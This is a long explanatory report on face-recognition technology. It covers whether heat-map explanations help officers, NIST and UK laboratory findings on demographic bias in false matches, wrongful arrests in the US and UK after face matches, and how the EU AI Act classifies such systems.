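Developers usually choose heat maps by mathematical tests, which are much cheaper than experiments with people. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the two kinds of test agree. Each of 166 participants saw maps from one of three methods and estimated how accurate an image classifier was. The methods were Grad-CAM, LIME (which alters parts of an image and records the effect) and guided backpropagation (which traces positive influences back to the pixels).

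Guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical tests, but Grad-CAM helped people most. People's trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the three methods. Every group saw a map, so the experiment shows which method was more useful but not whether any of them was better than no map. Participants also had to judge the classifier as a whole, whereas an operator has to judge a single result.

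Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap between how heat maps score on tests and how much they help people. They measured how well each map located the object in a photograph, then compared this with how often people judged the classifier's label correctly. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so a map's score barely predicted its usefulness. These tests measure whether a map locates an object. The deletion test for faces measures whether it locates the pixels that drive a match score, but a map could do well on that test and still be of no use to an officer.

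Asking people which explanation they like can't replace testing their decisions, since the most popular text in *Found in Translation* contained mistakes. The survey *Deep Face Algorithms* includes a user study of how useful various methods are, but its purpose was to design visualizations for AI practitioners. Developers may prefer a map that helps them fix a network, even if it doesn't give an officer the help needed to reject the wrong person.

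### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomly assign working border officers to four groups.

| Group | What the officers would see | What the group would show |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Two photographs | How well officers do alone |
| Score | The photographs, the system's verdict, and its score with the threshold marked | What the system's answer adds |
| Explanation | The same, plus a heat map or text explaining the result | What the explanation adds |
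| Placebo | The same, plus an explanation taken from a different pair | Whether the content of the explanation matters |

The placebo group matters because of the object map in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. If officers did just as well with an explanation from the wrong pair as with one from the right pair, the benefit would come from looking again, and a reminder to look again would be simpler to provide.

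The false matches used to test people should be ones that a real system made. Edakoth and colleagues found such matches by running photographs of 2,087 people through four commercial algorithms and picking the highest-scoring pairs of different people at three levels of strictness. Then 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs each, without seeing the algorithm's answer. People were worse at catching the false matches that had passed stricter thresholds, and their performance varied by algorithm. An agency should therefore test its officers on errors from its own system, at the threshold it uses.

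The experiment would need a large collection of photographs to find enough false matches. With 2,087 people there are about 2.2 million possible pairs, so a threshold that allows one false match per million pairs would produce only about two. The experiment should include lookalikes as well as errors caused by shadows, hands or a second face in the picture, and report the results separately.

Mismatches should also be rare in the experiment, as they are at a border. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, nine of every 12 pairs were mismatches, which suited that study's purpose. When mismatches are rare, officers must judge many more pairs to produce enough data. Suppose officers who see only the score catch half of the false matches, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60 percent. By the usual standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false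 alarm), they need about 390 judgements of false matches in each group. If 2 percent of pairs are false matches, an officer who judges 500 pairs sees ten of them, so each group needs about 39 officers. Judgements by the same officer tend to be similar, which could double the number of officers needed.

At ten seconds a pair, the test would take each officer nearly an hour and a half. If false matches were as rare as passport fraud, estimated at one in 400, an officer would have to judge 4,000 pairs to see ten false matches. In that case, researchers could mix the test pairs into routine work over several months, as Dror and Wertheim did with fingerprint examiners, and step in before a test pair affected a real traveller.

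The researchers should include every officer in the analysis, even those who ignore the explanations, and report how many false matches each group caught and how many correct matches it overruled. If both numbers rose, the explanations might only have made officers more suspicious, which a supervisor's written instruction could also do. The researchers would need to measure sensitivity to find out whether officers had become better at telling false matches from correct ones.

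Testing explanations on candidate lists would require a separate experiment with forensic examiners, using blurred probe images and many lists that don't contain the right person. An explanation for each face might help examiners reject such a list, or it might give them a reason to accept the stranger listed first.

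## How does opacity affect judgements of fairness?

An explanation covers one match at a time, but unfairness usually shows up only when someone counts a system's errors by group over thousands of comparisons. A system can have a large difference in error rates between groups, called a demographic differential, even when each result looks ordinary to the operator.

### One threshold, two meanings

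Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide deck updated in December 2025, gives the practical reason that a system usually can't reconfigure itself according to who is in the probe image. A shared threshold can cause harm when scores for pairs of strangers follow different patterns in different groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that an algorithm's scores can be higher overall for one group than for another, even when all the photographs are good.

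Suppose two photographs of the same person score 0.70 on average, whether the person belongs to group A or group B. Photographs of two strangers average 0 if both are from group A and 0.05 if both are from group B. All the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.45. The last row assumes prior odds of 1 to 10,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate at the threshold | 1 in 294,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
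| Likelihood ratio for a score of 0.50 | 36,000 | 3,400 |
| Probability that a pair scoring 0.50 is a true match | 78% | 25% |

The two groups' averages differ by only half a standard deviation, but group B has about nine times as many false matches. This is because false matches come from the high end of the score distribution, where a small shift in the average has a large effect. A score of 0.50 is strong evidence against someone in group A but much weaker evidence against someone in group B.

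In both cases the operator sees a score of 0.50, a threshold of 0.45 and the word "match". Studying the photographs more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because it lies in how the system scores other pairs of strangers. Calibrating likelihood ratios on both groups together has the problem Geradts found. With equal numbers from each group, a score of 0.50 would get a ratio of about 6,200, which is too low for group A and too high for group B.

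The make-up of the gallery also affects how often a search returns a false match. NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The system falsely matches one pair of women in 100,000, one pair of men in 10 million, and never a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then returns a false match about 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

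### What NIST has found

NIST measures these differences without inspecting how the systems work internally. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers have never seen. To measure false matches in one-to-one comparisons, it pairs good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000.

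At that threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. A border officer who knew only the overall rate would badly misjudge a match between two elderly Nigerian women.

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, averaged NIST's March 2025 results for the ten best algorithms. False matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Missed matches varied much less between groups.

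Algorithms also differ in how unequal their false match rates are across groups. NIST estimates these rates from its search tests. By its estimates, one algorithm falsely matched West African women about 60 times as often as Eastern European women, and another only about 4 times as often. A buyer can therefore reduce the disparity by choosing an algorithm with a smaller one, without knowing how either algorithm works.

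Some of the largest ratios are uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists notes that dividing one small group's error rate by another's magnifies chance variation. If photographs from some countries more often carry the wrong name, more of their correct matches will also be counted as false. According to the report, Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company, said the company finds a gap between racial groups of only about 1.5 times in practice. Klare has an interest in the answer and the report gives no data for the figure, so I would give NIST's results more weight, at least for good photographs.

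Nobody has a reliable figure for poor photographs, because researchers lack a large collection of surveillance images labelled with each person's identity and group. NIST expects poor quality to widen the gap between groups for some algorithms and narrow it for others.

### The test of the UK police database

Police forces across the UK search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested that algorithm in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published in December. The laboratory used the same 401 volunteers and 180,000 gallery images as in its test of the Idemia algorithm. The gallery had about 30,000 images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men.

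When the right person was in the gallery and the laboratory set no threshold, the algorithm ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It did almost equally well for every group. Differences between groups appeared in searches for people who weren't in the gallery. The first six rows of the table show how often those searches returned somebody, and the last row shows how often the algorithm found people who were in the gallery.

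| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right person found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

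At a threshold of 0.80, a search for an absent Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return somebody as a search for an absent white woman. The exact ratio is uncertain because only 60 volunteers were Black women and the rate for white women is close to zero. But chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between Black women and Black men, or between white people and the other two groups.

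A false match puts the person in the gallery at risk of becoming a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image.

The test also shows that "fairer" can mean either that false matches are spread more equally between groups or that every group has fewer of them. When the laboratory gave each group equal weight and set no threshold, Black women were the top result in 20 percent of searches for people who weren't in the gallery, and white men in 13 percent. With a threshold of 0.70, their shares of the false matches were 37 and 4 percent, but false matches were rarer for every group. I think the drop in false matches matters more to someone in the gallery, though a police force that looked only at shares would conclude that the threshold made the searches less fair.

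The laboratory concludes that who the police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. If the probe images had matched national arrest figures, white men would have taken 47 percent of the first places without a threshold.

### What raising the threshold cost

At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the algorithm missed more people, and the miss rate differed by group. It found 99.0 percent of the Asian men in the gallery but only 83.0 percent of the Black men. Being missed benefits a guilty person but not a missing person, whom police may also look for in the database.

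Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

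At about 25,000 searches a month, that drop would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. Potential matches include false ones, so to judge the loss, the council needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct. The published figures don't show that. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of the correct matches, but the loss would probably be much larger with blurred images from real cases.

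The Home Office, which is responsible for the database, and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold forces now use, so outsiders don't know which column of the table applies. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the share of people found at the operational setting at over 99 percent. If that figure comes from the same test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. At the settings tested in that range, between 10 and 72 percent of searches for Black women who weren't in the test database returned somebody. The summary describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

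The data protection regulator didn't know about the problem either. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The laboratory had measured the bias, and officials could have disclosed both the results and the threshold, so neither gap in knowledge was due to the complexity of neural networks.

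### Can human review remove the bias?

According to the Home Office, the police trust their existing training and procedures to "protect the public from the identified bias". A trained user looks at every potential match, and an investigating officer then reviews any that the user confirms. Both must treat the result as intelligence and look for other evidence. Forces have also reissued their training and guidance.

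These steps surely prevent some mistakes. Either of the two reviews may eliminate a weak likeness, and an alibi can rule out even a perfect lookalike. But the laboratory did not test human review, and the Home Office summary gives no figures for how many false candidates reviewers reject in any group.

Review can also reduce the number of errors without reducing the inequality. If a system ran 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women who aren't in the database, at a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory's figures imply that about 99 searches for Black women and one for a white woman would return a false candidate. If reviewers rejected 80 percent of the false candidates in both groups, an average of about 20 would remain for Black women and 0.2 for white women, so the ratio would be unchanged. To reduce the figure for Black women to 0.2 as well, reviewers would have to reject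 99.8 percent of the false candidates in that group.

Reviewers may well do worse for some groups than for others. People recognize faces of their own ethnicity more accurately than other faces, an effect that the Federation of American Scientists describes as long established. If most reviewers are white and reject only 70 percent of the false candidates who are Black women, 30 of every 100 remain, compared with 20 if they rejected 80 percent. Grother also lists an unfamiliar demographic group among the conditions in which software far outperforms people.

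The system's answer may sway reviewers too. In the experiments described earlier, people accepted more mismatches when a label read "same", and passport review staff judged fewer than half of their candidate lists correctly. None of those experiments tested the police's two-stage review, so they can't show how often it fails, but they make it hard to justify confidence in that review without measurements.

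A reviewer who is reminded that the system is biased still doesn't know which result to doubt. The reminder could even lead some reviewers to reject correct matches of Black women while still accepting the closest lookalikes. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) were less reassured than the Home Office. These police and crime commissioners and deputies, who oversee the forces, found no evidence of harm in any individual case but put that down to "luck" rather than "design". The police inspectorate has since been asked to examine the safeguards.

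One technical remedy, recommended by NIST, is to base the threshold on the group with the highest false match rate, which is close to what the police chiefs tried. Another is to replace the algorithm, and the Home Office has bought Idemia's for this purpose. When the National Physical Laboratory tested it, a range of thresholds produced no errors in any group. At much stricter thresholds, differences in missed matches returned. At 7727, the algorithm found 95.3 percent of Black men and 90.2 percent of Black women. The result is promising, but the police gallery is about 100 times as large as the test gallery, and many of the probe images will be of lower quality.

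### Testing from outside and looking inside

The laboratory's test established that the Cognitec algorithm treats groups differently, but it didn't establish why. A general difficulty with women's faces can't be the whole explanation, because at 0.80 the algorithm returned false matches slightly more often for Asian men than for Asian women. A general difficulty with Black faces can't be the whole explanation either, because the false-match rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent.

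Training data is the most commonly suspected cause of unequal error rates between groups. A network trained on few faces from a group may not learn to tell its members apart. The Federation of American Scientists cites findings consistent with this explanation: algorithms from East Asia do better on East Asian faces, and Western algorithms do better on white faces. But it also cites experiments in which balanced training data still produced unequal error rates, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer results. Hairstyles, lighting and the quality of gallery photographs may also contribute.

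A researcher trying to separate these causes would want to examine the training data and retrain the network with one thing changed. Companies generally don't allow this. The network's internal values alone would be less useful, since the numbers in an embedding aren't labelled with what they represent.

Commercial secrecy was an issue in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live face recognition in Cardiff. He argued, among other things, that the force had not met its legal duty to consider whether the software might discriminate. The computer scientist Anil Jain gave evidence that such software can be biased, but he couldn't assess this product because its maker kept the details of its training data confidential.

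The court accepted that the maker might have understandable commercial reasons for secrecy. But it held that the police force itself had a duty to check, directly or through independent tests, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias, and that the force had never tried to do so. Having an officer review each alert wasn't enough, because people also make mistakes in identification. The court did not find that the software was biased.

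The force had some figures on the people its system had flagged, but it had deleted the data on everyone else the cameras scanned, so it couldn't work out error rates by group. If 5 of 100 false alerts involved Black people, the system may be fair or badly biased, depending on whether Black people made up 5 percent of the crowd or 1 percent.

The supplier had given an assurance that its training data was diverse. Even if that was true, it wouldn't have settled the question, because balanced data can produce unequal results. One training collection had equal numbers of faces from four ethnic groups, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. An outside test measures the errors directly, without requiring the supplier to reveal its data. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory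 test an NEC algorithm this way.

A police force should test a face-recognition system to find out whether it is unfair, and a developer should examine its internal workings to find out why. Neither method shows whether a particular match is false, though testing can show that similar matches are wrong more often than others.

The two methods can also work together. Klare credits NIST's tests with helping the company find and reduce differences between groups. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of leading algorithms and found that some companies had cut their relative gaps within two or three years, while others had not, and at a few the gaps had grown.

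### Do vision-language models have the same bias?

A police force can't assume that a new kind of system will have the same pattern of errors as older ones. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (March 2026), Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested nine small, openly available vision-language models. They showed each model pairs of faces and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each pair was to show the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two different scores.

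FaceLLM, the only one trained specifically on faces, was the most accurate. The table shows its equal error rate for each group in two collections of photographs.

| Group | IJB-C | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| African | 4.7% | 35.3% |
| White | 5.5% | 27.9% |
| East Asian | 4.3% | 21.2% |
| South Asian | 4.0% | 29.1% |

In the IJB-C collection, white people had the highest error rate for FaceLLM and for four of the other seven models. In RFW, people of African descent had the highest rate for all eight models. Testing on only one collection could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which group has the highest error rate. IJB-C usually has more pictures of each person, and the researchers averaged the scores across them, which helps explain its lower error rates. Their sample had only 670 comparisons between people of African descent, against 5,000 between white people.

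A model can look fair because it performs equally badly for every group. In the benchmark, a model called Ovis had nearly equal false match rates across the groups in RFW, but its error rate was 49 percent, about the same as guessing. A buyer should look at the error rates themselves as well as any summary of how evenly they are spread.

These models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of models a force could buy now. But they show why each model needs its own test, on photographs like those it will be used on.

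### Can a heat map reveal unfairness?

Suppose the system in the first example falsely matches two strangers from group A and two from group B. The heat maps for both pairs might correctly mark the eyes and nose. But neither a heat map nor a written explanation would show that false matches happen nine times as often in group B, because each describes only one pair of faces and the false match rate is calculated from many.

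A heat map could still sometimes expose a cause. If it marked the edge of a headscarf instead of the face, an operator might suspect that the system handles people in headscarves badly. But a gap in the training data leaves no such object to mark, and people in the experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues couldn't reliably spot such gaps from heat maps.

Heat maps may be more useful after a group test has found a difference. A developer could collect several hundred false matches of Black women and of Black men, and compare which regions the maps mark in each set. If hair stood out only for the women, the developer could cover it, or retrain the network on more varied hairstyles, and then run the group test again to check whether the change had reduced the false matches.

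## What has happened when police relied on face matches?

Under national policy, British police should treat a face match as intelligence that gives them a reason to look further, not as evidence that justifies an arrest. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators didn't know this.

### What inspectors found in Britain

The Home Office asked for the inspection when it published the test that found bias in the national database's algorithm. According to the UK government's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, the Forensic Science Regulator would support the inspectors. The inspectors looked only at retrospective searches, in which police compare an image from a past incident with stored photographs.

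Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' main findings. Some investigators "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries before acting on potential matches". In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took what the inspectors call inappropriate action. Some users had also searched with blurred images or images containing several faces. An investigator who receives only a name and a custody photograph can't tell that the search used such an image.

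"Some" and "a small number" don't give a rate, and police run so many searches that even a low rate would matter. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate as reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 percent, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. If investigators acted on one in a thousand of those without proper checks, that would be about 216 cases a year.

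A possible match isn't always useful. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 4,006 searches by police in Scotland and found evidence of a positive match or lead in only 81 of them, or 2 percent. The higher percentage probably counts whatever the software returned, while the 2 percent counts only results that somebody had confirmed.

Searching is also becoming more common. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports 252,798 retrospective searches for 2024. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, the inspectorate told forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the databases before closing an investigation.

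The data protection regulator, the ICO, found similar gaps. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes audits of Leicestershire Police's retrospective searches and of Essex Police, which had already paused its live system after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems. The ICO published a fuller report in August, after auditing five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live systems than for retrospective searches. The ICO asked for senior oversight, better training, and records of where each image came from, how police used it and who received it, which investigators need to find out how a match came about.

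A British case described by Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, shows that having officers check a match may add little. Thames Valley Police had footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, and a search matched it to Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, 100 miles away. The investigating officers compared the pictures and agreed with the match. Choudhury, who is 26 and has a beard, says the burglar looked about 18 and had no facial hair. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police still held him for nearly ten hours. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they could see from the footage that he wasn't the suspect.

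The force apologized for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, because the officers had made their own visual assessment. His photograph was in the gallery only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the picture, and the new arrest has added a second one.

### Three American arrests, step by step

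Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, sued several police agencies in June 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organization, represents him. The table is based on the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) and gives his side's allegations. The case began when a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home.

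| Step | What the police had | What they could have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Grainy surveillance footage | Whether the image was good enough to search |
| Candidate list | Several possible matches, including Dillon | How often candidates from images this poor are right |
| Officer's enquiries | A report that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, Dillon's denial, and a licence-plate search that didn't place his vehicles in the county | Whether Dillon had ever been to Jacksonville Beach |
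| Photo line-up | A witness who picked Dillon but hadn't seen the crime | Whether the witness would have picked any close lookalike |
| Warrant | An application that left out the evidence in Dillon's favor | Whether a judge who saw that evidence would still approve the arrest |

The search covered a Florida database that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images would produce about 38 false matches on average. The system's training materials warn about poor images but set no minimum quality and leave the decision to the user.

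Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives Dillon's similarity score as 93 percent. His lawyers cite the same number in the complaint when they warn against treating such a score as a probability.

The line-up depended on the match, though it looked like independent confirmation. Police fill a line-up with innocent people who resemble the suspect. A face search picks the suspect because he resembles the culprit, so he will probably be the closest likeness to the culprit in the line-up whether or not he is guilty. The likelihood ratio of a witness picking him is therefore close to 1, which means the choice adds little to the evidence.

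According to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*, an investigator first telephoned Dillon in December 2023, and police arrested him eight months later. They had plenty of time in between to check where he had been. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, arrested after another police force's face search made her a suspect. Fargo police were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to take tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts. Police in neighboring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran fake IDs through their own face-search software, a Clearview AI product, Ratanpal (2026) of MPR News reports. The software returned what the West Fargo chief called a "potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps, according to Reason's *Fargo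 Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

West Fargo police didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they shared their report with Fargo police. According to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*, Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed the report included surveillance images. This matters because even a correct match to the photograph on a fake ID identifies only the person in the photograph, who may not be the person carrying the card. The detectives could have asked West Fargo police which image they had searched.

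A Fargo detective then compared the bank footage with Lipps's driver's licence and social media pictures. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, the detective wrote in court documents that Lipps's facial features, body type and hairstyle appeared to match. Fargo police did not contact her before US Marshals arrested her in July 2025. She had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dismissed the charges, and The Jerusalem Post reports that she was released on Christmas Eve. Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards, but their chief later admitted mistakes.

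The detectives who sought Kimberlee Williams knew even less about the face search that produced her name. Yu and Wessler describe the case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the ACLU, which represents her. Someone had impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

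The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from "facial recognition software", but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. They could easily have thought that a person had identified her and that the first county's suspicion was separate evidence.

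Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. They didn't check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, had been in Maryland, although her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma. They also didn't follow up the name on a fraudulent check from one of the incidents, or tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021.

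### How many people has this happened to?

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after an incorrect face match. By June 10, Dillon's lawyers counted 15. The addition appears to be Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May. Beau Burgess, a Florida man on the list, faced fraud and theft charges in Orlando after a search with a grainy surveillance photograph, according to Ban the Cams' *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026).

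Counts differ partly because new cases keep coming to light, sometimes years later. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but the case didn't become public until January 2025. Williams's case took almost five years to become public. Any count from 2026 therefore probably misses some arrests from the past few years.

Counts also depend on which cases qualify. A list restricted to searches by police might leave out Williams, since nobody knows who ran the search in her case. A list that included disputed matches would be longer. The ACLU list, for example, doesn't include Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale after a search that gave a low-confidence result. Lynch maintained that the match was false but couldn't get enough information about the system to challenge it.

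### Would an explanation have prevented these arrests?

For most of the people on the list, police probably didn't need an explanation of the match to doubt it. Yu and Wessler describe at least eight of the 14 for whom police had, or could easily have found, a reason for doubt unrelated to how the software worked. Williams, Dillon, Lipps and Randal Quran Reid lived far from the crimes, and police apparently never checked whether they had been in the area. Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

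Some of these clues are more obvious in hindsight, and the ACLU chose which details to report. But asking where a person was on the day of a crime is ordinary police work.

An explanation might have strengthened the case against some of these people. Even an accurate heat map would probably have marked a lookalike's eyes and nose. The Fargo detective's note about facial features and hairstyle, which helped put an innocent woman in jail, reads much like the explanations that vision-language models write.

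The opacity of the score may still matter. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer who sees a "93% match" can't tell what the score is based on or what it means. This could help explain why an officer would give so little weight to other evidence. Suppose an officer reads 93 percent as the probability that Dillon is guilty, which is odds of about 13 to 1. The officer then learns facts, such as Dillon's denial and the licence-plate search, that are together ten times as likely if Dillon is innocent. The odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, so the officer still thinks Dillon is probably guilty.

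If the officer knew that only 5 percent of candidates from images this poor are the right person, the same facts would reduce the probability of guilt to about half a percent. (Both the 5 percent and the factor of ten are invented.) To reason this way, the officer needs an error rate from realistic tests and a warning that the score isn't a probability, but doesn't need to know how the network compares faces.

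In the Lipps and Williams cases, the detectives who relied on the results lacked even the basic information of which image had gone into each search, though somebody else knew it. A short record attached to the name each search returned would have helped, and it would cost much less than building an interpretable face matcher. A person who wants to challenge a match in court, as Lynch did, may need to know much more about the system.

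### The case for the police

Police can fairly say that their rules already forbid what went wrong. Jacksonville Beach's written policy, in force two years before Dillon's arrest, describes search results as "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to make their own identification. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), an article in a biometrics trade publication, blames police for treating candidate matches as probable cause, the US legal standard for an arrest.

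But according to Dillon's lawyers, the policy doesn't specify what corroboration officers need or when an image is too poor to use. An officer could see a likeness between the two photographs and believe that this was enough corroboration. Detroit and Indiana have a more specific rule, which bars police from arresting someone based only on a face match and a photo line-up. A supervisor can check compliance by reading the warrant application.

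The searches also produce useful leads. *Police use of facial recognition* notes that retrospective searches can help identify missing or dead people as well as suspects. In Scotland, 24 of the 81 positive results came from a database used to investigate child sexual abuse. Two percent may be reasonable if a search takes a few minutes and investigators discard the incorrect candidates.

Live systems have a better reported record. According to POST, 10 of 2,077 live alerts in London were false, or about one in 208, and police made 962 arrests. In a later pilot in Croydon, south London, police reported one false alert after scanning almost half a million faces, though Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that they hadn't published the full evaluation. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts among 1.38 million faces, but a civil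 liberties group there disputes how they calculated the error rate.

The error rate depends heavily on whether errors are divided by the number of faces or the number of alerts. Nine errors in 1.38 million faces is about one in 153,000, but an officer responding to an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which is always higher.

Live systems have fewer strangers to match by mistake than a search of old footage, because their watchlists are much smaller than the national database. An officer can also ask the matched person for identification on the spot and often settle the question within minutes. By contrast, police first questioned Dillon by telephone, and nobody from Fargo contacted Lipps before her arrest. The figures for live alerts don't count people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

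### What these cases can't show

The known arrests show how a human check can go wrong, but not how often. When a detective rejects a false candidate, nobody files a lawsuit or writes a news story, so the published cases are almost all failures.

Other errors are never discovered. A person may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence, or never learn that a face search led to the arrest. In Williams's case, even the court that approved her arrest didn't know about the search. South Wales Police has said that its use of the technology "never resulted in a wrongful arrest", according to Computer Weekly, though the force may have meant only live use. It later paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongfully arrested after a face match and held for 13 hours.

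Dividing the known errors by the number of searches would therefore give a misleadingly low rate, because it would mostly reflect how rarely such cases become public. The Florida system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year, while the 15 known arrests come from the whole country over more than seven years.

The list is also weak evidence about bias in the software. Most of the people on it are Black, which fits the higher false match rates that laboratories have measured for Black faces. But the pattern could also reflect whom police search for and whose photographs they hold.

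Inspections avoid part of this problem because inspectors can examine cases that never reached a court or a newspaper. Inspectors can see that an investigator acted on a match without other evidence, but the file may not show whether the suspect was innocent.

Researchers could get a better estimate by following a random sample of possible matches until police had confirmed or ruled out each one. If police had wrongly arrested 20 people in a sample of 1,000, the true rate would probably lie between 1 and 3 percent. The sample would also show how many false candidates the reviewers had caught. But researchers can't sample searches that nobody recorded, and CaraComp's summary of the inspection lists missing records among its findings.

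## What do laws and courts require operators to understand?

Lawmakers and judges have tried three ways of dealing with a face match when nobody can see how the system produced it. They can require someone to explain the match, require the police to disclose how accurate the system is and how they used it, or require independent evidence before an arrest, whatever the system reports. The third requires the least of operators, who could follow it without understanding the system at all.

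### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed duties to make a system understandable. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. This covers both police searches of old footage and live identification through street cameras.

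The category excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and the Act's entry for border control excludes the checking of travel documents. One-to-one passport gates and phone face locks therefore fall outside the rules. The lawmakers reasoned that such checks affect people's rights much less than identifying crowds does. That is probably true of a typical check, but an officer at a gate can still admit an impostor or detain the wrong traveller. Some American gates search a gallery of expected passengers. Their officers see the same word, "match", but these gates would be harder to classify.

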